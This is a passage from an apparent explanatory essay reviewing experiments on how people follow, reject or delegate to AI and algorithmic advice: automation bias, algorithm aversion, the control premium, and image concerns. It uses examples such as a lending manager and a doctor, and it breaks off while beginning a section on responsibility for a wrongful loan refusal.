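KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research, describes the 14-point difference as a drop relative to unassisted doctors, but both groups in the Pakistani trial had AI. Some of the difference must come from the help that the second group didn't get on three cases, which isn't the same as being misled. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 40 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with a right one, but only 14 points lower than with no chatbot. The Pakistani trial measures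 only the gap between wrong and right AI advice.

It also suggests that the doctors did a fair amount of checking. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average. Doctors would then have reached the right leading diagnosis in between 54 and 62 per cent of the cases that ChatGPT got wrong. No group of doctors worked alone, so nobody knows how much higher that figure would have been without ChatGPT's recommendations.

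### Is it sensible to follow a source that is usually right?

One objection to all these experiments is that people are used to advice that is usually good, and the researchers make it bad without telling them, then count following it as a failure of judgement. Shaw and Nave accept part of this, writing that surrender isn't inherently irrational and that deferring to a better system may be the best policy.

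Their own figures support the objection more than they mention. The chatbot in the first experiment was right half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the problems overall, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. If people had used it in the same way, any chatbot that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would have raised their accuracy, and one that was right 95 per cent of the time would have raised it to 69 per cent.

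Experiments with planted errors exaggerate the total harm. If an AI is wrong half the time and people follow 80 per cent of its wrong answers, they make 400 such mistakes in every 1,000 consultations. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, they make 8. But people may well be more likely to miss any particular error in ordinary use, because they stop looking for failures that seldom happen, whereas frequent errors in an experiment give them many chances to become suspicious. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, for example, people who were told after each problem whether they had been right soon learned that the chatbot was unreliable. With an AI that is right 99 times in a hundred, the same feedback would mostly encourage them to trust it.

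Evidence from real work is limited and mixed. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. These errors occurred naturally, and clinicians accepted them far less often than in laboratory studies, but still often enough to harm patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary practice, found that notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were indistinguishable from notes by those who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a comparison would be unlikely to reveal doctors who accepted a rare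 wrong suggestion.

The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. A person who can't judge an answer and has no time to look it up is right to go with the source that is more often correct. The objection is much weaker when checking takes almost no effort, as with the price of the bat and the ball or the five answers that the teachers only had to count, because even a small chance of error then justifies checking. People seem to follow this logic only partly. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which students learned beforehand that ChatGPT was unreliable both at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. They checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics, which some of them said they had trusted from the start.

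The objection doesn't justify people's confidence either. It can be sensible for the lending manager to go along with the program when she has no idea whether a borrower will repay. But if she signs with the confidence that people in these experiments reported, the bank will wrongly believe that she formed her own opinion. If she instead records that she couldn't tell, the bank knows that it has only the program's opinion and can ask someone else about a large loan.

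## Algorithm aversion: rejecting advice better than one's own judgement

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, most people who consulted the chatbot accepted its answer, right or wrong. Forecasting researchers had worried for decades about the opposite problem. Many people still preferred a human forecast, even though simple formulas had predicted at least as well as experts in almost every comparison since Meehl's.

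### Betting against a better model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one possible cause. They suggest that drivers who pick a slow route themselves think little of it, but lose trust in a satnav that makes the same mistake. If so, people should be willing to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In a practice stage, some people saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. All but the last group learned each applicant's true result. Everyone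 then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. They made one choice for all ten and could not switch between applicants.

The model was not a good forecaster, but it was more accurate than people were. It missed by 22 percentiles on average, while people missed by 27. Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it much less often than people who hadn't. Seeing their own predictions fail did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

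In another study, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Two more used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The table compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's. The falls are approximate, estimated from the published test statistics by assuming that about half of the participants chose the model overall.

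| Study | People's error compared with the model's | Fall in choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, self or model (361 people) | 21% larger | 41 points | 33 points |
| Students, stranger or model (354) | 21% larger | 24 points | 17 points |
| Airlines, self or model (410) | 96% larger | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| Airlines, repeated (1,036) | 93% larger | 16 points | 12 points |

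The effect appears in every study, but it is much smaller where the model's advantage was large. That may be because people noticed the advantage, but the airline studies also differed in other ways. For example, they were run online and paid participants for a single forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large repeat because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would be within five percentiles of the actual result 47 per cent of the time, when the true figure was about 18 per cent. People who had seen both sets of forecasts put the model at 37 per cent and themselves at 32, so on average they still overrated the model and thought it better than themselves. Yet most people who had watched the model bet on the human.

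The large airline study may help explain why. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected 16 and 9. (The true figures were 6 and 2.) Although both expectations were lower by about half, this group reported less confidence only in the model. They were just as confident in their own forecasts as people who had seen none, even though they had learned that their forecasts were seldom exact.

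### The same advice under another label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, appeared to find the opposite. They measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears 160 and changes her guess to 150 has moved halfway, so she has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then heard an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45 per cent, compared with 30 per cent among those who thought it came from other people. For forecasts of pop songs' chart positions, the weights were 37 per cent for the algorithm and 21 for people, and for guesses about how much one stranger would like another, they were 38 and 26. Since the advice was identical, only the label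 can explain the difference. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice instead, by 14 points on average.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model's forecasts also either preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline choice without any record of past performance, 88 per cent of people chose the model over another participant's forecast, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's confidence in their own judgement. A wish for control may also contribute. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the 2015 team, found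 that people accept a model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts.

Either result could apply to the lending manager, depending on whether she sees the program's mistakes. If the bank tells her about every loan that goes bad, she is like the people who watched the model fail. But she may wait years for that news, and she never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Until she sees the program's mistakes, she is closer to Logg's participants, who knew only how the advice was labelled.

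### Three meanings of aversion

Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for at least three things:

- dislike, which means preferring a human adviser to an equally good algorithm;
- underuse, which means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants;
- abandonment, which means giving up on an algorithm after an error that one would forgive in a person.

Suppose the manager puts a borrower's risk of default at 20 per cent. A colleague puts it at 10 per cent, and on another file just like it the program also gives 10 per cent. She keeps her 20 per cent both times. She shows no dislike of algorithms, because she treats the program and her colleague alike. But she underuses the program if its estimates are much better than hers. If they are also better than her colleague's, she underuses the program more than she underuses him, even though she ignores both equally. She has not abandoned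 the program, because she never relied on it.

Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in US national security to make the same estimates, and gave them the same advice. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When given the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public. This difference in accuracy is uncertain because it rests on only three events. One was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, which the advice rated 20 per cent likely. Tesla fell short by fewer than 4,000 cars, and if it had delivered slightly more, ignoring the advice would have looked like the better decision.

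People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still underuse it. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's guesses. They gave the person's advice a weight of 24 per cent and the algorithm's 34 per cent. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person's advice about 50 per cent and the algorithm's nearly 100.

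Medical patients can show the opposite of algorithm aversion. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study reported as showing that people always prefer a human. They found that this held only when the human and the AI had equal records. When people knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it.

| | Dislike | Underuse | Abandonment |
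|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who ignores everyone | No | Yes, if the program is better than she is | No |
| People advised by the average of 314 guesses | No, they favoured the algorithm | Yes | Not tested |
| Patients choosing a provider | Yes, when records were equal | No sign of it | Not tested |
| People who saw the 2015 model forecast | Not before seeing it | Yes | Yes |

Algorithm aversion is usually defined as preferring human judgement to an algorithm known to be at least as accurate. This definition mixes disliking algorithms with underusing them. A patient who chooses a doctor over an AI with the same record fits the definition but loses no accuracy. Underuse directly affects the quality of decisions, while dislike and abandonment matter because they may cause underuse.

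### What moves people towards or away from algorithms

Seeing an algorithm make errors is the cause of aversion with the best experimental support, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned who would see them. One explanation is that people expect too much of machines. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite research in which people often assume that algorithms are nearly perfect, lose trust quickly when they make mistakes, and excuse the same mistakes in humans.

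How harshly people judge an algorithm's mistakes also depends on who they think normally makes the decision. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) described mistakes by humans and algorithms to 1,199 people across two studies. People judged the algorithm more harshly than the human when they read that humans normally made such decisions. The difference shrank or disappeared when they read that algorithms normally made them. On this evidence, some of the aversion arises because people dislike departing from the norm, and it should fade as algorithms become the norm.

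Expertise tends to make people more reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, as with the national security professionals, but its effect is hard to separate from that of general confidence. Those professionals also resisted human advice, and they differed from the public in other ways (67 of the 70 were men, for example).

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. The attraction experiment is an exception, unless what matters is whether the question has a right answer. A guess about how a particular woman would rate a particular man can be right or wrong. Choosing a film for oneself is more a matter of taste, and a friend may know things about the person choosing that a recommender system doesn't.

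High stakes seem to make people more cautious about algorithms, especially in medicine, criminal justice and war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. One disaster cannot show whether the stakes, the stress or something else led the crew to disbelieve the system.

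### What people say and what they bet

Much of the evidence on medicine, moral decisions and custom comes from people's reactions to imagined situations, where rejecting an algorithm has no consequences. In 2023 Himmelstein and Budescu reported that people who said they preferred human advice were not more likely to use it. General surveys are weaker evidence still. One survey, which found that 42 per cent of Americans did not generally trust AI, came from a company selling an AI product.

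When money depended on the choice, people who had seen no record of performance tended to favour the algorithm, contrary to what such surveys would suggest. But people still abandoned it after seeing it err, even with money at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues tested three payment rules on 206 people who had seen both forecasters perform, and the aversion persisted under each. It was strongest under the most generous rule, which paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles. That rule made people more confident in their own forecasts without changing their view of the model.

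The sums were small. Betting on themselves in the first study cost participants about 40 cents on average, and some might well pay that for the fun of making their own predictions. These results don't show what people would do when much more is at stake, such as a bank manager whose career depends on the decision.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports that familiarity with AI does not simply turn distrust into trust. The study surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft in an imagined military task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

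People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Those with a little were prone to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser sounded also affected the results.

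The curve compares different people at one time. Those who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or occupation, and nobody followed beginners to see whether they moved along the curve as they learned. The results were public by June 2023, when ChatGPT was still new. If the curve describes how one person changes, the spread of chatbots since then should have moved many people from mild aversion to over-reliance.

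Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was closer to the level the algorithm warranted. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The surveys were also about two years apart, and young people everywhere gained experience with AI in that time. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a small course credit that they received whether or not their answers were right.

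### Aversion to chatbots, and its size beside over-reliance

The best recent evidence from real work comes from an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The company gave randomly chosen customer service workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could use, change or ignore the draft. The best performers used the assistant less, followed its suggestions less closely and were more sceptical of it in a survey.

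The best performers' reluctance resembles that of the national security professionals, but it may have been justified. When they did use the assistant, their customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the routines of workers who were handling several chats at once. Because it made the best performers' service worse, the fact that they used it less than their colleagues is not evidence that they used it too little. Weaker performers gained the most in customer ratings.

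In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who got pay and feedback saw the chatbot make errors, but they became more selective instead of abandoning it. One likely reason is that they could judge each answer separately, whereas participants in the 2015 study had to accept or refuse the model for all ten applicants at once. Testing whether the original effect occurs with chatbots would require showing people a chatbot's record beside a human's and making them bet on one.

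People follow chatbots' wrong answers at a much higher rate than they reject the right ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants followed about 80 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted and rejected about 7 per cent of the right ones. Those rejections may not reflect algorithm aversion, because nobody tested whether people would have rejected a human's answers as often.

With an accurate AI, however, people can make more mistakes by rejecting a small share of its right answers than by accepting a large share of its wrong ones. If people kept to the same rates with a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, in 1,000 consultations they would reject about 69 right answers and accept about 40 wrong ones. Rejecting right answers becomes the more common mistake once the chatbot is right more than about 92 per cent of the time.

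## Paying to keep the choice

A person who turns down good advice may overrate her own judgement or simply want to decide for herself. Either motive could explain why the people Logg and colleagues studied were less willing to choose the model over themselves than over another participant. Economists try to separate the two motives by measuring the control premium, the expected payoff that a person gives up to make a decision herself.

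### Putting a price on choosing

Suppose a woman will receive £100 if she picks the better of two investments. She is right 60 per cent of the time but believes she is right 70 per cent of the time. She can hand the choice to a free adviser whose record she knows. She turns down advisers who are right 80 per cent of the time, accepts those who are right 90 per cent of the time, and is indifferent at 85 per cent.

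At that point the adviser's choice is worth £85 to her on average and her own is worth £60, so keeping the choice costs her £25. But she believes her own choice is worth £70, so £10 of the £25 comes from overconfidence. The other £15 is her control premium, the amount she knowingly gives up to choose for herself. This calculation works only if she knows the adviser's record. If she had to guess it, ordinary caution about an unfamiliar adviser would look like a preference for choosing.

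Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured the premium with algorithms as the advisers. Fifty people first made 120 choices between pairs of coloured shapes. In half of the trials the right shape earned £10, and in the other half the wrong shape lost £10. Their task was to discover what, if anything, made some shapes better. No shape was better, and everyone got the good outcome exactly half the time. In the next 120 trials, participants either chose a shape themselves or let an algorithm choose. Each trial had a new algorithm, with its success rate and fee shown on the screen, and participants no longer saw the results.

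Delegating was the better option in half of these trials, but people delegated in only 29 per cent. When delegating would have paid more, they still kept the choice in 47 per cent of trials with gains and 48 per cent of trials with losses. When keeping the choice would have paid more, they delegated only 5 per cent of the time.

| | Trials with gains | Trials with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the person's own choice | £5.00 | −£5.00 |
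| Value of the algorithm's choice at which people delegated half the time | £8.15 | −£0.82 |
| Amount given up to keep the choice | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| The same, after removing overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

Participants thought they picked the right shape 57 per cent of the time, so they were only slightly overconfident. Their overconfidence explains no more than about a fifth of what they gave up. The premium was no smaller for losses, although one might expect people to delegate unpleasant choices to avoid regret. On average, participants ended up about 70 pence a trial worse off than if they had delegated perfectly. This is less than the premium because many offers were clearly good or clearly bad.

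The size of the premium is less certain than its existence. Participants owed the fee only if the algorithm was right, but an example in the paper subtracts it even when the algorithm is wrong. Any participants who made the same mistake would have underestimated what they could earn by using the algorithms. Participants who delegated also had to watch a two-second message saying that the adviser was choosing, and some may have found picking a shape themselves less boring.

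Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues go further and conclude that people knew they were losing money. Their evidence is that participants estimated fairly accurately how often they had made the right decision about delegating. But an accurate estimate of how often they were right doesn't show that they made the wrong decisions knowingly.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with human partners. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their own estimates of who would be right, people should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time. They did so 65 per cent of the time, and gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings.

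In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the question in a setting more like a firm. Participants in their long laboratory experiment valued the right to select a project beyond the money it brought them. However, the decision also affected other people's payoffs, so Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) point out in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* that the experiment did not isolate the wish to choose for oneself. A right to decide what happens to others is also a form of power, and some people may want it for that reason.

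### The people who would rather not choose

In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp rule out overconfidence in a different way, by offering people a choice between two things they like equally. Nobody can then expect to choose better than someone else would, so anyone who pays to choose must value choosing itself.

The 1,422 participants, recruited online, made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery always offered a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. The other offered an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, and a program kept changing that prize until it found the amount at which the person should like both lotteries equally. Participants then decided, at a series of prices, whether to pick one of the two lotteries themselves or have another participant pick for them. Some prices were negative, so people received a bonus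 for choosing.

About 54 per cent of participants were willing to pay to choose, 27 per cent were willing to pay to have someone else choose, and 19 per cent would pay for neither. If people gave up the same percentage of the stakes in a decision worth £100, those who wanted to choose would give up £14 on average, and those who wanted someone else to choose would give up £9. The average over everyone would be about £5 in favour of choosing.

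People who wanted to choose gave up an average of 184 points, worth less than 20 pence. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with students and higher stakes, 46 per cent paid to choose and 23 per cent paid not to. On average, students would still pay to choose, but the median student would pay nothing.

The method depends on people liking the two lotteries equally, and there is good evidence that they did. Those who kept the choice split almost evenly between the lotteries, 49.3 to 50.7 per cent. The premium was also about as large among people whose answers were highly consistent, so confusion doesn't explain it.

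It is harder to say what they were paying for. Leaving a choice to a stranger may feel like leaving it to chance, which some people dislike and others enjoy. Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss. The average premium fell by half, although 47 per cent of people would still pay to choose. If people were paying only to avoid chance, they should have paid at least as much to avoid the coin toss as to avoid the stranger. Some of the premium therefore seems to be for keeping another person from deciding, so it is risky to apply these figures to an AI, which is neither a person nor a random device.

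The average makes it easy to overlook the 27 per cent who would pay not to choose. An AI that takes over a decision relieves them of something they dislike, so a bank that gave every lending manager the final say would please some and burden others. People may also hand over a choice for a separate reason, to avoid being blamed for it.

### Would they delegate to a person?

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human. The same participants stated how willing they were to delegate to each, with money at stake. They used both too little, even when they knew that both performed better than they did. If they had turned down the AI because they distrusted machines, they should have been more willing to delegate to an equally good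 human.

This is hard to square with a general distrust of AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much of what looks like algorithm aversion is a preference for deciding, which would apply to any delegate. Overconfidence would also make people turn down both, though, so the comparison with a human settles only part of the question. The three explanations differ in what else they predict:

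| Change | If she distrusts AI | If she is overconfident | If she is attached to choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an equally good human delegate | She prefers the human | She turns down both | She turns down both |
| Show her how often she is wrong | Little effect | She delegates more | Little effect |
| Let her adjust the AI's answer slightly | Little effect | Little effect | She uses the AI more |

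Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) made the change in the last row and found that people used a model's forecasts more when they could adjust them, even slightly. A small adjustment gives little protection against a model that is badly wrong, so it should not do much to reassure someone who distrusts the model, but it does let her take part in the decision. However, she might think the model is nearly right and that her small correction will remove the remaining error, in which case overconfidence would also help explain the result.

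An employer's best response depends on why people resist handing decisions to the AI. Publishing the AI's accuracy or explaining how it works may win over someone who distrusts it, but offers nothing to someone who already believes the AI is better and still wants to decide.

Both attachment to choice and distrust make people reluctant to use algorithms. In the 2015 experiments, people who had watched the model make mistakes became less willing to use it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecast. Neither option let them make the forecast themselves, so they must have lost confidence in the model. Attachment to choice better explains why people underuse an algorithm they have never seen fail, while distrust explains why they abandon one after seeing it make mistakes.

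### An adviser or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people try three ways of sharing decisions with the same language model. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser proposed a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on the move the player had planned. A delegate made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players decided at each turn whether to use the help.

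| | Would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| No AI | 21% | – |

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 54 per cent of the maximum, so the delegate would raise this to about 62 per cent. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern a mismatch between preference and performance. Players with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals and fell back on cautious trades, such as one-for-one chip swaps.

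The result is weaker than the table suggests. The delegate's advantage has a p-value of 0.03, which rises to 0.10 after the correction for testing three kinds of help, so it could well be due to chance. The players also didn't know that the AI traded better than people, because the instructions deliberately left this out, so they can't have knowingly given up money to keep control. Some of the gain from delegating went to players who had not delegated, which gave each player less reason to delegate.

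The coach's low score is also evidence that control isn't the whole explanation. Players with a coach had to plan each move before getting any input from the AI, so they had more control than with a delegate, but they didn't like the coach any better. They may have wanted the final say without having to think up a move, which the adviser allowed. However, with both the coach and the adviser, players spent about ten of the 60 seconds in each turn waiting for the AI.

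### Being seen to follow the machine

A worker might willingly follow an AI in private but override it when someone is watching. In that case she is protecting her image, and she would stop overriding the AI if nobody could see how often she agreed with it.

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people identify blurred pictures over 50 rounds. In each round they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, and they could win $5 if their final answer in a randomly drawn round was right. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won. Half knew from the start that the researcher would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with other people.

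That was enough to change their behaviour, although it did not affect their pay. They switched to the AI's answer in 4.5 fewer rounds out of 100, from a base of 44, and their accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 per cent. Almog uses these two differences to estimate how often people were right when they kept their own answer because of the call. At 85 per cent accuracy, the AI would have been right in 3.8 of those 4.5 rounds. Accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, so people must have been right in 1.1 of the 4.5 rounds, or about a quarter of them.

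This is a rough estimate, since both differences have wide margins of error, and it is probably too high for the participants. People could switch only when they disagreed with the AI, and an AI is less accurate in those cases than overall. Here the AI was probably right in about three-quarters of them, which would lower the participants' figure to about 15 per cent. On either figure, they did much worse than if they had switched.

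*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a later field experiment in which 450 freelancers were hired for a similar task. Those whom a human resources specialist rated best would get a second job at twice the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent for the others, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 per cent compared with 79.1.

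They had little apparent reason to worry. Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. He told another group the same thing, and also that the specialist knew about their good record, but they still held back. To find out what they feared, he let workers choose which quality the public feedback on their profile would praise. When the feedback would also mention their use of AI, more than twice as many asked it to praise their confidence in their own judgement.

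Their fear turned out to be realistic. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, and paid them according to how accurate the person they were matched with would be. These raters still marked people down for following the AI. On average, switching to the AI's answer three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. A worker who expects to be rated this way may be right to override good advice, even though her employer gets worse work as a result. A bank that tracks how often its managers override the AI, to check that they are paying attention, could give them the same reason to override.

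### What people say they would hand over

Most of these experiments use tasks that matter little to participants, such as picking shapes. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 everyday tasks that an AI agent might do, from booking a trip to helping with emotional distress. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it they would want the AI to do if it could do the whole task.

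They wanted to hand over the whole task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. The rest wanted something in between, and the answers varied a good deal by area:

| Area | Hand over the whole task | Hand over none of it |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Communication | 25.3% | – |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

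Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people wanted to keep oversight or final approval. One participant, for example, wrote that they wanted an AI to arrange appointments but ask before confirming any. Yet only 9 per cent of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or the final say. Far more included a request for the AI to help with the task (66 per cent) or carry it out (48 per cent), and some included both.

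In the survey, the amount of automation people wanted was much more strongly linked to their trust in the AI than to their wish to keep doing the task. People who rated their trust one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation on a similar scale. Those who rated their worry that life would become less fulfilling one point higher wanted less automation, but by under a tenth of a point. It makes sense that trust mattered more in the survey, because people had to guess how well the AI performed. The delegation experiments seem to conflict with these results, but their participants knew how well the AI performed.

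The answers were also hypothetical, as nobody gave up money or control. All of the participants had used AI before, and most viewed it favourably. When people have to weigh a benefit against control, their choice also seems to depend on the situation. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, found this in an experiment that made people trade one against the other, and he warns against explaining the results by a general aversion to algorithms.

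### Is it a mistake to keep the choice?

It may seem obvious that someone who refuses the best recommendation has made a mistake. The argument needs three premises:

1. The AI's recommendation is better than what the person would choose.
2. Choosing brings the person nothing beyond the result.
3. The person has no right to accept the loss that comes from refusing.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises together, because she would be giving something up for nothing. If the second is false, the conclusion can still follow from the first and third, because she would be spending something that belongs to someone else.

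"Better" in the first premise depends on an objective. Suppose an AI recommends a resort to a woman planning a holiday, based on reviews, prices and her past trips, but she picks a village where her grandmother grew up. The resort may have been the best choice given the information the AI used, but that information didn't include what she wanted from this trip. She has not paid a control premium, because her choice was better by her own standard.

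A doctor also has a good reason of this kind, and is right to refuse an AI's recommendation, if the AI recommends the treatment with the longest expected survival and she knows that her patient would rather have a shorter time at home than a longer one in hospital. But she needs some evidence of what the patient wants, because the patient's objective is the one that matters. Appealing to things the AI doesn't know is easy, and people often do it badly. Almog cites a study of a bail court by Angelova and colleagues, in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges may have cared about things the researchers didn't measure, but anyone who relies on that defence should be able to say what those things were.

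People disagree more about whether choosing is itself a benefit. Many enjoy planning a holiday, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite research in which people valued things more if they had picked them than if someone else had picked identical things for them. Choosing can also change the person who chooses. *Autonomy by design* treats forming genuine values as part of being autonomous in a field, along with being able to make informed judgements. A traveller who always accepts the recommended resort, for example, may never find out that she prefers mountains.

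The shape experiment gives critics of the control premium a strong reply. Its participants had no taste to express and nothing to learn, since the results were random and, in the delegation part, hidden, yet they still paid to choose. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people value choice because their own choices usually suit them better, a rule of thumb that mostly works but can lead to serious mistakes. On this view, people who pay to pick between meaningless shapes are following the rule where the reason for it no longer applies. The habit can also become expensive without people noticing, because they never get a bill that would make them ask whether choosing was worth the money. A saver who manages her own pension and earns 4 per cent a year, when a fund would have earned 5, ends up with a quarter less after 30 years.

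The best defence of keeping the choice is that a preference is not a mistake just because it costs money. A person who pays for a cinema ticket hasn't miscalculated because she could have waited to see the film at home for less. To show that people are making a mistake, a critic would have to show that they would change their minds if they understood the price. In the shape experiment, the screen showed the algorithm's success rate and fee, and people still kept the choice. In the lottery experiment, those who answered most consistently paid just as much as the others. If people want to choose and know what it costs, an economist who tells them to maximise their winnings is replacing their goal with his own.

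This defence is convincing for the holiday. The traveller enjoys choosing and bears most of the consequences, so she can decide whether the pleasure is worth it. It is less convincing for the saver until someone shows her the difference in pounds. If she then keeps managing her own pension, she is paying for something she values, though her family may disagree with her decision.

The argument fails for the doctor because of the third premise. Suppose the AI recommends the treatment that best serves the patient's wishes, and the doctor chooses another because she would rather decide for herself. She gets the satisfaction of choosing, but the patient's health suffers. She could hardly tell him that she knew the other treatment was better for him but wanted to choose. The patient can refuse the same recommendation because he wants to decide for himself, since the body and most of the risk are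 his.

A doctor's best reply is that future patients need doctors who can still judge for themselves when the AI fails, and that she will lose this skill if she never uses it. This is a serious reason, but it concerns results rather than the value of choosing. It would justify practising on cases where a worse decision does little harm, but not overriding the AI whenever she feels like it.

The lending manager is more like the doctor than the traveller. She may override good recommendations because she is overconfident or because she wants the decisions to be her own. Either way, the bank would lose money on bad loans, and borrowers who would have repaid would not get a loan.

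## Who is responsible when the AI decides

Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The lending program wrongly matches her with a previous tenant at her address who defaulted, and recommends refusal. Her file contains a letter that would clear up the mistake, but the lending manager signs the refusal without opening the letter. The nurse borrows elsewhere and pays €900 more in interest. "Who is responsible?" could mean who caused her loss, who deserves blame for it, who is legally liable, or who feels answerable to her.

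### One wrongful refusal, four questions

The program's error, the manager's signature and the bank's decision to use the program all helped cause the refusal. If any one of them had been missing, the nurse would probably have got her loan. The program can be a cause without having a mind, just as a burst pipe can.

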